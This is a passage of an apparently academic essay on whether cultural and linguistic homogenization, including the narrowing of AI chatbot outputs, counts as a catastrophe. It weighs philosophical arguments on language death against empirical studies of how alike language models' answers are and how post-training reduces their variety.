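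Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he could have broken up the statue and used its uniquely rare material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view we should keep the *David*. The bias has limits, and a large enough improvement can outweigh it. In the notation that Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, uses, replacing *x* with *y* is right only if

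*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where *x* and *y* are the intrinsic values of the two things and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has as an existing thing. If a statue is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, the replacement must be worth more than 13. Even then, Cohen thinks, we should lament what has gone.

Bader objects that the *Eve*, once carved, would have extra weight of its own, so people would have no reason to regret afterwards an exchange they had every reason to resist beforehand. Pugh and colleagues point out that few people would object if Michelangelo wanted to break up a minutes-old *Eve* to make a still better statue, so the *David*'s long history seems to explain most of the reluctance to destroy it. That helps the case for languages, most of which also have a long history. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grounds the bias in people's attachments, which fade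 gradually after a loss. This explains why people want to restore what they have recently lost, but it gives little reason to protect a language that nobody alive cares about.

Applied to culture, Cohen's argument blocks one easy defense of homogenization, that what replaces the lost thing is better. Clearer prose for everyone does not cancel the loss of a dialect, just as a better statue would not cancel the loss of the *David*. But the argument leaves the size of Δ open, and a modest bias toward existing things cannot turn a modest loss into a catastrophe. The thing lost must also have been worth a great deal. A language is a good candidate, since generations of speakers built it together.

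Hale's concern is also wider than Cohen's. Hale wrote that a living tradition changes, and he regretted losing what Damin might have become as well as what it was. A concern for the conditions in which new traditions grow gives a reason to mourn the poems that nobody will now write in Damin, which Cohen's bias toward existing things does not.

### Worlds that have already ended

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2019) writes in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that Indigenous peoples in North America have already lived through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by other people. In the 19th century, the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and different plants and animals. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte quotes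 the scholar Larry Gross's statement that "Indians survived the apocalypse" and argues that his people now live in what their ancestors would have regarded as a dystopia.

Whyte also writes that when colonizers cut a people off from a plant or animal, the loss is much like extinction for that people, even if the species thrives elsewhere. He has often discussed this comparison with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes. A worldwide count of species would not show this loss of access. Counts of languages can also miss local losses, because a language with a million speakers in the capital may be gone from the valley where it began.

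Whyte describes the Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, as having migrated repeatedly and reorganized their political institutions with the seasons, so he is not defending a fixed way of life. He is horrified that another power took away much of their ability to decide how to change. This is a good answer to the objection that all cultures change anyway. It also makes AI a less clear case, since people mostly choose to use chatbots, though communities have little say over what the models learn or which languages they handle well.

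Whyte criticizes writing about climate change. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related complaint about research on existential risk, whose leading definitions they describe as "all fixated on future value". They note that under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. The destruction of an existing people's world would count only if it changed humanity's long-run prospects. They add that identifying threats to humanity's "potential" requires choosing among rival values, and that a small and unrepresentative group has been making that choice.

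Bostrom could reply that he defined a category for setting priorities and never denied that other losses are terrible. Cremer and Kemp instead want researchers to study global catastrophes separately from the question of which societies are good. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because definitions of a global catastrophe usually count deaths, with thresholds such as a tenth of humanity. The end of the Crow way of life, which many Crow survived, would not meet such a threshold, though the colonization of the Americas might, since Whyte quotes an estimate of 50 million Indigenous deaths, perhaps a tenth of the people then alive.

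### The language or its speakers

Perhaps people who mourn a language are mourning something else. *The death of languages* (2017) argues that part of the sadness comes from oppression, loneliness and bereavement, which are bad whether or not a language dies with them. To test this, we can imagine a community that keeps its customs, prospers and suffers no injustice, but loses its language.

Nowak thinks its speakers would lose something even then. What people do with words depends on both what they say and how they say it. Changing the words of a poem makes it a different poem, and a slur insults partly because of who has used it before. Speakers of a language share thousands of such associations. The last speaker can still pronounce every sentence, but nobody else is left who would recognize the associations, so some jokes, endearments and poems are no longer possible. The loss resembles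 that of the Crow warrior, who needed an enemy able to recognize a coup.

If that is right, a language is valuable because it lets its speakers do things they can't do any other way. This makes it hard to say how their grandchildren are harmed. The grandchildren are at home in the new language and nobody has silenced them, so on Nowak's account the harm falls mainly on those who knew the old one. One response is that the language was also an achievement in its own right, as Krauss believed. Another is to leave the matter to the community, as Hale did when he said of Damin that if the Lardil had let it disappear, "that would have been their business".

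Leaving the choice to a language's speakers is the better response, but they must be in a position to choose. In Peach Springs, Arizona, the tribal council and elders wanted to keep the Hualapai language, and the school taught in it. Interviews with parents in 1982 nonetheless showed that children spoke mainly English, even at home, while the adults around them spoke mainly Hualapai. A people can lose a language it wants to keep through the small choices of children too young to weigh them.

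### What an archive saves

Krauss urged linguists to compile a grammar, a dictionary and a body of texts and recordings for every threatened language. Such an archive preserves most of the scientific evidence and some of the literature. It also keeps revival possible, like the revivals of Hebrew and, on a much smaller scale, Cornish.

It does not keep the practice going. Hale thought a revived Damin would be exciting but would be a new tradition, because nobody survives from the world in which men once used it. Davis observes that the Modern Hebrew spoken in 1920 was largely a recent invention of Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his collaborators. He also describes Joubert Yanten Gómez, a young Chilean who taught himself Selk'nam some forty years after its last native speaker died. Gómez apparently has no community to speak it with.

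Defenders of revival can argue that a revived language is valuable even if it differs from the original. *Why we should revive dead languages* (Oxford University Press, 2020) describes languages as building blocks of a community's identity and authority, and a partly invented language can support both. An archive therefore makes the loss of a language less final for descendants, though it doesn't undo the loss for those who suffered it.

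### Dialects and prose styles

Most of the effects of AI models measured so far concern variety within a language, so the view applies to them only if it also counts losses of that kind as catastrophes. Davis raises the issue with Chaucer's English, a cultural treasure that is as different from any present-day language as many of the languages activists now try to save. He seriously asks whether we should weep for its passing. He also doubts that the usual arguments support any sharp line between varieties worth preserving and the rest.

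Nowak's argument covers dialects too, since a regional phrase carries associations that its standard equivalent lacks. He accepts that every change in a language therefore loses something of value, but replies that people can tell large losses from small ones. Some such distinction is essential, because in Language Matters' *The Crisis*, Crystal says that one language dies every two weeks on average, and if the loss of every dialect and style also counted, catastrophes would happen far more often than that.

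One way to sort the cases is by whether anyone has lost the ability to do something that mattered to them. Chaucer's English changed slowly enough that parents and children always understood each other, so no generation was left without anyone to talk to. When a dialect's last speakers have nobody left to talk to, the loss is of the same kind as losing a language, though usually smaller, because neighboring dialects preserve much of its grammar and vocabulary. Losing a prose style rarely has this effect. A member of parliament who stops using ChatGPT can immediately return to the old style, and colleagues will still understand it.

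## The view that cultural narrowing is a lesser harm, or no harm

By 2000 Eyak, the Alaskan language whose death Krauss had compared with the loss of the panda, had one speaker left, the 81-year-old Marie Smith Jones. In *Let them die* (Prospect, 2000), the writer Kenan Malik thought this might be tragic for her but denied that anyone had violated her rights. She could speak Eyak whenever she liked, and although nobody else wanted to or knew how, Malik thought she had no right to a listener.

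Critics of the catastrophe view make four separate arguments: speakers choose to give up their languages and customs, people can live well without one intact culture of their own, new variety replaces the old, and deadlier risks deserve more alarm. Someone who thinks speakers choose freely may see no harm in narrowing at all, while someone more worried about deadlier risks can agree that the harm is real and still want the money spent on pandemics.

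### What speakers choose

Linguists have written far more about what people lose when they give up a language than about what they gain. In *Language Endangerment*, Mufwene names Ladefoged's 1992 reply to Krauss as an exception. Ladefoged asked whether linguists are justified in condemning people who find another language more useful than their ancestral one. On this view, parents who want their children to speak the language of schools and employers are making a decision about their own family, whose needs they understand better than a visiting linguist does.

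Nancy Dorian, a linguist who had spent years documenting the dying Gaelic of East Sutherland in Scotland, published a reply to Ladefoged in 1993. She has also described an "ideology of contempt" toward subordinate languages. Such contempt can make people ashamed of their language, and they may then drop it without preferring the alternative.

Contempt alone is not enough to kill a language, though. Mufwene (1998), in *The Ecology of Language*, points out that Europeans despised the local languages in all their colonies but mainly displaced them where they settled and drew everyone into a single economy, as in North America and Australia. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, an ordinary worker could earn a living without English or French, and the local languages survived.

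Two American dialects illustrate the same point on a smaller scale. Outsiders look down on both Gullah, the speech of black communities on the Sea Islands of South Carolina and Georgia, and the English of Ocracoke, a white island community in North Carolina. Gullah has survived, while Ocracoke English is in danger. According to Mufwene, this is because richer newcomers mix with and marry the people of Ocracoke but live apart from Gullah speakers. He adds that Dorian herself attributed the loss of Gaelic among Sutherland's fishermen to economic pressure, not to a loss of pride.

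People who learn a language for economic reasons are still under pressure. A fisherman who needs English to sell his catch has a good reason to learn it, but he would not have needed it if the buyers had learned Gaelic. Still, the evidence shows that minorities often understand the choices they are making. Edwards, in *Language Revitalization and its Discontents*, cites a history of Gaelic in the Scottish Highlands. Parents there accepted schooling in English, yet they protested when the church sent them ministers who spoke no Gaelic, and their protests over land management turned violent. Since they were willing to protest about these things, they were presumably not too intimidated to object to the schools.

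Edwards takes seriously the reply that minorities have been "taken in". Psychologists in the 1960s found that members of small language communities may come to share the majority's low opinion of their speech. When the Highland parents chose a school, they wanted their children to know English, but that doesn't mean they wanted grandchildren who knew no Gaelic. Crystal, whom Davis quotes on this, worries that later generations "will not be in any position to choose". He accepts that a community has the right to decide, but thinks outsiders should help make sure it considers the consequences.

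### The gains from a shared language

Malik goes further than Ladefoged and holds that a shared language makes culture better. He argues that the more widely people can talk to one another, the more open they will be to new ways of thinking. He says most languages die because their speakers want a better life, and he calls the local ways of life they leave behind "often simply degrading and backbreaking".

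Malik repeated the argument in *Romancing the Tongue* (2011), after reports that the last two speakers of Ayapaneco, an Indigenous language of Mexico, refused to speak to each other. He wrote that a language with even a few hundred speakers is not a language but a private conceit, like a child's secret code. This is wrong. Mufwene notes that small communities in rural Africa have kept their languages thriving as long as the surrounding economy did not put them at a disadvantage.

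Malik also traces the wish to save languages to the German thinker Johann Gottfried Herder, who believed that each people had an unchanging spirit which its language expressed. Later writers turned that idea into theories of race. Malik is right about this history, but it is a poor objection to saving languages, because one can believe that Eyak let its speakers do things they could not do in English without believing that those speakers had a racial essence.

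In *The Cosmopolitan Tongue*, the linguist John McWhorter (2009) argues that languages differ mostly by accident. When a population splits, each group's pronunciation drifts until, after enough centuries, neither can understand the other. Latin *augustus* became *agosto* in Spain and *août* in France, and nothing in the character of the Spanish or the French explains the difference. He also argues that a culture can outlive its language. Black Americans have a vibrant culture in English, not Yoruba, and Native Americans who no longer speak an ancestral language would bristle at being told they are no longer Indian.

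McWhorter concludes that the main loss is aesthetic, and that outsiders, often professional linguists like himself, mostly feel it. He asks whether it would be inherently evil for humanity to have one language, and says the idea is less disturbing if we imagine that language to be Eyak. In a follow-up, The New Republic's *Dying Languages Should Be Saved* (2009), he insisted that linguists should record dying languages "diligently and copiously", and he doubts only that communities can keep speaking them.

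Preserving a language can also harm people. Davis quotes the philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, who points out that languages store mistakes and hierarchies along with knowledge. English speakers once classed whales as fish, and some languages have honorifics that perpetuate caste distinctions. A young woman who stops speaking such a language may be glad to be rid of the forms of address that marked her as inferior.

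One objection is that people can learn a second language without giving up the first, so the gains from sharing a language do not require the loss. McWhorter replies that when a family moves to the city, the children speak the old language only at home, feel more comfortable in the new one, and use the new one with their own children. Edwards likewise thinks bilingualism is often a temporary stage. A language is safest where people need it at home, at school or at work, and few small languages are now needed in any of these places. Individuals can keep both languages, but it is harder for a whole community to keep doing so than the objection implies.

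Malik says most languages disappear without suppression, but McWhorter writes that violence, annexation and cultural extermination killed most of the Indigenous languages of North America and Australia. If McWhorter is right, the argument from choice cannot excuse those losses, though it may still apply to languages that families are giving up today. The Mixe linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil told the Mexican congress that languages do not die but "are murdered", and readers quoted her in a letter criticizing *Language as Refuge*, a World Literature Today column. The column had described a less clear-cut case, reporting that Tanzanian officials promoted Swahili to build a nation and that at least some of the people whose own languages declined approved.

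The argument from choice applies to AI models only if people are choosing the uniformity, and often they probably aren't. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct an email wants a correct email, and may not notice that it now sounds like everyone else's. The argument weakens further if people adopt a common style only because everyone else has, since they might all prefer that nobody had adopted it.

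The argument also weakens where the tools work badly in people's own language. If a Welsh speaker writes to the council in English because the chatbot's Welsh is clumsy, that choice shows a preference for good prose rather than for English. Researchers could test this by offering people equally good help in both languages and recording which they pick. If most still picked English, that would be strong evidence for Ladefoged's side.

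### Cultural materials without a single culture

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave an influential liberal argument for protecting minority cultures. Freedom means being able to choose how to live, he argued, and people can choose only among options that mean something to them. They learn what the options are, and why anyone would want them, through the language and history of their own society. Someone whose culture collapses therefore loses part of the ability to choose. Kymlicka concluded that national minorities have a claim to govern themselves, while immigrants have a claim to join their new society on fair terms.

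This shows that people need some culture, but not that they need the one they were born into. Kymlicka answers that leaving one's culture is so hard that it resembles taking a vow of poverty, which some people do willingly but justice cannot demand of anyone. Not all philosophers find this sufficient. In *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, Callan judges that the first version of the argument left too much unspecified, and that a later version solved some of the problems but created others.

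The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need cultural materials to build a life, but that these can come from many cultures. His example is a person of Irish descent in San Francisco who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera and practices Buddhist meditation. Each activity draws its meaning from some tradition, but not from the same one. Kymlicka replies that this person does all this in English, within American society, and so has an ordinary culture with some borrowings.

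Lear's account of the Crow supports Kymlicka. A warrior on the reservation could not simply add farming to his existing pursuits, because the pursuits he had built his life around had all disappeared at once. Waldron's view fits best where people borrow from other cultures while their own way of life is secure.

*Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* holds, citing Waldron, that people can fully evaluate their own values only if they can compare them with those of people from other cultures. This is another good reason to open a culture to outsiders. It also gives cosmopolitans a reason to care whether other cultures survive, because a single worldwide culture would leave people no other culture to compare with their own.

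An invented example shows how much narrowing Waldron can accept. Suppose ten towns of equal size each cook in a single style of their own. The effective number of styles is 1 within each town and 10 across the whole region. Then the towns trade recipes until people in every town cook all ten styles equally often. The towns have become indistinguishable, but nothing has vanished, and everybody can now eat ten ways. For towns of equal size the quantities fit together like this:

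effective number for the region = effective number within a town × effective number of distinct towns

Before the trading, each of the ten towns offered one thing, and each offered something different. Now every town offers the same ten things. The total variety is unchanged, since 1 × 10 equals 10 × 1. The differences between towns have collapsed, but the choice within each town has grown tenfold, and for Waldron the choice within each town is what matters.

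Now suppose that the ten styles blend into three, and every town has all three. A villager who grew up with one style is better off than at the start, but a person who had got used to ten has lost most of them. On Waldron's own terms, then, the relevant measure is the range within one person's reach. A model that can explain Buddhist meditation and Italian opera to anybody widens that range, unless its explanations are shallow. *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes research in which AI reduced Diwali and other Indian traditions to generic, dull descriptions. If people who rely on models come across fewer kinds of story and argument than before, cosmopolitans have as much reason to complain as Kymlicka does.

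### Whether new forms replace the old

As Liu reports from a feature in Nature, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, says that globalization has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, while new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. If that continues, culture is narrowing in some places but not in general, and a count of dying languages leaves out the new cultures.

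Languages form as well as disappear. French and Spanish grew out of the everyday Latin of soldiers and common people, and Haitian Creole, which Davis says has 13 million native speakers, formed only three or four centuries ago. Berreby suggests that today's big languages may in time split into families as Latin did.

However, new languages do not appear as fast as old ones disappear. McWhorter cites an estimate that 6,000 languages will dwindle to 600 within a century, an average loss of 54 a year. Even on the generous assumption that every living language splits in two once every thousand years, only six new ones would appear each year at first, replacing one loss in nine, and that number would fall as languages disappeared. Creoles form faster, but only in unusual circumstances, which in Haiti included slavery. Mufwene complains that linguists ignore new varieties, but also concedes that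 these need not match the losses in number or have the grammatical structures that vanished with the old languages.

In McWhorter's account, languages diverge only when their speakers live apart for centuries, which creates another difficulty for Berreby's suggestion. English speakers in Lagos and London now watch the same films and may ask the same chatbot to fix their prose. Social distance can partly substitute for physical distance, as Gullah shows, but few people would want segregation as a way to preserve or create dialects.

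Acerbi's argument is stronger for culture other than language. A new kind of music, joke or online community can appear within months, but it remains uncertain how much these new forms differ from one another. A thousand fan communities that all write in English, on a few platforms, could add less variety than was lost with a single tradition like Damin.

Liu also describes people who worry that readers will take their writing for a machine's, and says a growing number deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. Liu attributes this to a deep human wish to be distinctive, but cites no study of how common the avoidance is. The explanation is plausible, since teenagers have long dropped slang once their parents picked it up.

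People can avoid a style only if they can recognize it. Trott's *Language models and language change* describes an experiment in which nine people read 30 articles by humans and 30 by models and judged which were which. The five who often used models for writing were right 92.7% of the time on average. The other four were right 56.7% of the time, little better than chance, yet felt confident in their answers. The people who use models most are therefore best able to notice the common style, and the rest may absorb it without knowing.

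If careful writers all cut the same words because they sound like a chatbot's, their prose becomes more alike in that respect. Avoiding these words also mainly changes phrasing, since a writer can remove a chatbot's vocabulary from an essay without changing its argument.

Trott contrasts the fear of homogenization with what he calls the nova hypothesis, in which language splits into countless private idioms, each tuned to one user, and models translate between them. He judges that most of the research so far supports homogenization. That is evidence against the most optimistic versions of the resilience argument, but it covers only the first few years of a process that Acerbi compares with centuries of globalization. The resilience argument would fail if new genres, slang and customs began to appear more slowly than before, or if they grew more alike. To find out, researchers would have to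 record new forms as they arise and measure how much they differ, which is much harder than counting languages.

### Saving the word for risks that kill

The remaining argument is that narrowing is bad but should not be called a catastrophe, partly because using the word more widely makes it less useful as a warning. If people call two dangers catastrophes and one of them could kill a billion people, an official who hears the word knows there is an even chance that the danger is that deadly. If they use it for fifty dangers and still only one is that deadly, the chance drops to 2%, and the official might sensibly stop paying attention.

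The other part concerns money and effort. Bostrom warned in his 2013 article that altruism is too scarce to waste on pleasant projects that do comparatively little good. In the strongest version of the argument, a language may be precious, but the next million dollars will prevent more harm if it goes to stopping a pandemic or a nuclear war, because survivors can rebuild much of what they lose, and because a culture is also lost if everyone in it dies.

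Among writers on endangered languages, Davis comes closest to this argument because he explains why keeping a language spoken takes so much more than recording it. Somebody has to write and update textbooks and pay teachers, parents have to commit to using the language at home, and children have to give it hours they could spend on something else. Being bilingual seems to bring cognitive benefits, but Davis suspects that learning an instrument or singing in a chorus might bring as much benefit with less effort.

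Communities disagree among themselves about how to weigh language against other needs. In 1992 critics attacked the Academy of Mayan Languages for devoting so much work to reforestation when it had little money and people wanted immediate help with their language. Its supporters answered that a more prosperous community would have more power and prestige, which would benefit its language. Crystal, who tells the story, thought both sides had a point.

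The case also shows that protecting culture and saving lives do not always compete. Davis mentions research finding that members of disadvantaged communities who study and use their ancestral language have lower rates of suicide, addiction and unemployment. He cautions that people who are already doing well may be more inclined to study it. But if the language is partly responsible, then teaching it saves lives, and a health ministry could fund it for that reason, whether or not losing the language counts as a catastrophe.

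Not all the money comes from the same budget, either. A linguist who stopped recording Ket, a Siberian language, probably wouldn't take up vaccine research. The argument from priorities is strongest for people who could switch causes, such as philanthropists deciding what to fund or staff at an AI company deciding which risks to work on first.

Defenders of diversity could overturn the ranking by showing that cultural narrowing makes the deadlier risks worse, as MacAskill's argument about uncorrected mistakes implies. They could also show that narrowing is cheap to prevent. If a company could restore much of the lost variety by changing how it trains one model, the change would cost little compared with a vaccine program, and it could be justified even if narrowing ranks low among catastrophes.

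## How alike the models are, and why

Switching from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini takes a minute, but in tests it changes the wording and layout of an answer more than the main idea. If these models differed as much as people do, competition between companies would protect variety without anyone planning for it.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models came from more than twenty developers and spanned five years of releases, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

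People also have favorites, so Parikh compared the models with records of American students' first answers from around 2004. When asked for a tree, 31% of the students named oak first. Across the 14 categories with complete records, and with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. A group of people from more than one country and generation would probably have varied more. The students were more uniform than the models on one question. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers.

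The models also share a second choice, so avoiding the obvious answer adds little variety. When they were asked for a condiment and did not answer "ketchup", they answered "mustard" 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, 78% of answers to a request for an unusual fruit were durian or rambutan. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution.

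### Longer answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied fuller answers, which matter more to culture than a chatbot's choice of tree. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100, and had each model answer every one 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail, mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

Individual models repeated themselves heavily. When one model answered the same request several times, the average pairwise similarity in meaning between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

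These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people, so their study cannot show that models are more alike than people.

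Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used the river and only 13.6% the weaver, while many other metaphors appeared rarely. Among answers that gave just one metaphor, the river's share was 85% and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. The new answers therefore had one dominant metaphor rather than two, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

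*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares people with AI models on three standard creativity tests, taken by 102 people and 22 models available in 2024. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, another for a chain of associated words, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible. Software scored each answer's originality by its distance in meaning from the prompt or from the other words in the answer. To compare variety, Wenger and Kenett used seven models, each from a different developer, and measured the average distance between different participants' answers, where 0 means identical.

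| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between answers, models | Distance between answers, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the three tests, but the models' answers were more alike on all three. Part of the gap in similarity on the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distance between answers was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a smaller but still clear gap.

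The researchers also compared the seven unrelated models with five versions of Meta's Llama. The average distance was 0.445 among the unrelated models and 0.441 among the Llamas. Using models from different companies therefore gave almost no more variety than using several from one company, although with so few models the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Whether newer models are more alike

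In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) followed 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared each model only with those that other companies released at about the same time. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between them fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

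Both figures depend on a program that reduces each answer to a single point in a space of meanings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked that method against eight people's ratings of how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with the single-point scores and at 0.61 with scores from a method that matched answers sentence by sentence.

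Whether models appear to be growing more alike depends on how similarity is measured. Qiu and colleagues examined 15 models from five developers, one per developer per year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models shrank by 10% on the whole-answer score, in line with Patel and colleagues' findings, but grew by 9.6% on the sentence-level score. The models also came to differ more in vocabulary range and in how they ended their answers, while each model became more repetitive. These were fairly small models answering in English, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

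Someone who switches models today can therefore expect a similar overall answer with different details and a different closing line. This variety matters for linguistic diversity within English, but it is less useful to someone who wants a different opinion.

In Parikh's data on one-word answers, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the answers other models gave. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when some releases moved away again. When Parikh separated large models from small ones, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

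### Facts and values

Models might agree on trees and metaphors but still pass on a wide range of information. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models from late 2022 to 2025 about 155 topics, wording each request in 200 ways. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic.

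Newer models generally gave a wider range of claims, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the widest range, with an average of 2,621 claims per topic, but the top 40 results of a Google search contained 3,110, about 19% more. Models gave a wider range when they could draw on web pages while answering, and small models gave a wider range than large ones.

This improvement is compatible with the convergence Patel and colleagues found. Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims within each model, so two models could each make thousands of claims and still make the same ones. Their figure also pools answers to 200 versions of a request, so a user who asks once sees only a small part of that range.

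To see whose account of events the models gave, Wright and colleagues then compared their claims about topics tied to eight countries outside the United States with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries and the local version significantly better for none. The requests were all in English, so the result doesn't show what a user would get by asking in the local language.

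Researchers usually study a model's values by giving it questions from an international opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of each country. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's in most cases.

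Changing the language is less reliable. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) found that the default answers of an Anthropic model of that time were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the answers most similar to the views of people who speak it.

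A language is also a poor guide to a culture, since people in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico all speak Spanish but disagree about many things. Averages for "Spanish-speaking" opinion would hide the differences that defenders of diversity want to protect, so *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with individual countries. The study covers 13 countries, seven languages and 101 survey questions, with one model each from OpenAI (GPT-5.4), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3-235B).

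### Where the sameness comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two phases. They first train a "base model" to continue text, using vast amounts of writing, much of it from the web. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with training the model to imitate sample answers, followed by preference training, which favors answers that people or other models rate highly. The last step is often reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding correct answers to problems such as those in mathematics. Models could become alike in either phase.

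**Shared training text.** *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that models are alike partly because companies train them on the same collections of web pages, especially those derived from the public archive Common Crawl. To test this directly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on separate collections, which is expensive.

There is good indirect evidence that the sameness begins before post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about a thousand sample answers. Thirty of these showed how to phrase a metaphor, but none involved the topics tested later or the comparisons the model came to favor. The trained model still had a favorite comparison for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

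The researchers then tried to change the model's favorite comparisons. When they added one sample comparing time to a sandwich, the model never used that comparison, and its most common answer was still a river. It adopted the sandwich comparison only after they had repeated the sample five to seven times. But adding one sample of a comparison the model already favored raised that comparison's share of answers to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

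Fortier and colleagues also tested base models with no post-training. Given a plain opening to complete, Llama compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the opening began with "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors for time. With the same opening, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025, most often compared time to a thief. But all three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

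Explanations of what in the text creates these favorites are still conjecture. Word frequency alone doesn't explain them. Parikh found that the models' most common answer was the answer with the highest word frequency in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables were "potato".

**Training on other models' output.** Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, called a teacher. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the effect on output diversity in OLMo 3, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training. The "Think" version learned from the output of two teachers, and the "Instruct" version then learned from a broader mix. A third version, "RL-Zero", had only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the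 base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Sample answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The loss at the first stage was greatest with only two teachers. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. But users got better short stories in return. The Think and Instruct versions beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons, whereas RL-Zero won only about half.

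The experiment shows that teachers can narrow the model that learns from them. The idea that rival companies' models are alike because they learned from the same teachers is untested. Jiang and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation but note that companies keep their training details secret. Patel and colleagues could not separate the effect of shared teachers from the effect of shared text.

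Competing chatbots keep inventing a character named Elias Thorne. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked stories about an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. If other developers used the same stories or output based on them, that could explain why the character recurs across chatbots.

Training a model only for raters' approval favors always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a question and 40% prefer answer B. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will please a randomly chosen rater 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives A will do so 60% of the time.

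Developers usually soften this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If the reward for each answer reflects how often raters prefer it, the best result under such a penalty is

odds of A after training = odds of A before × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say the model began by giving each answer half the time, so the odds were 1. With β at 1, the odds become 1.5, and the model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. With β at 0.1, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model gives answer A 98% of the time. The minority view has nearly vanished, although no rater has changed their mind. Karouzos and colleagues cite theoretical work with the same conclusion, that a single reward can make a majority preference almost totally dominant.

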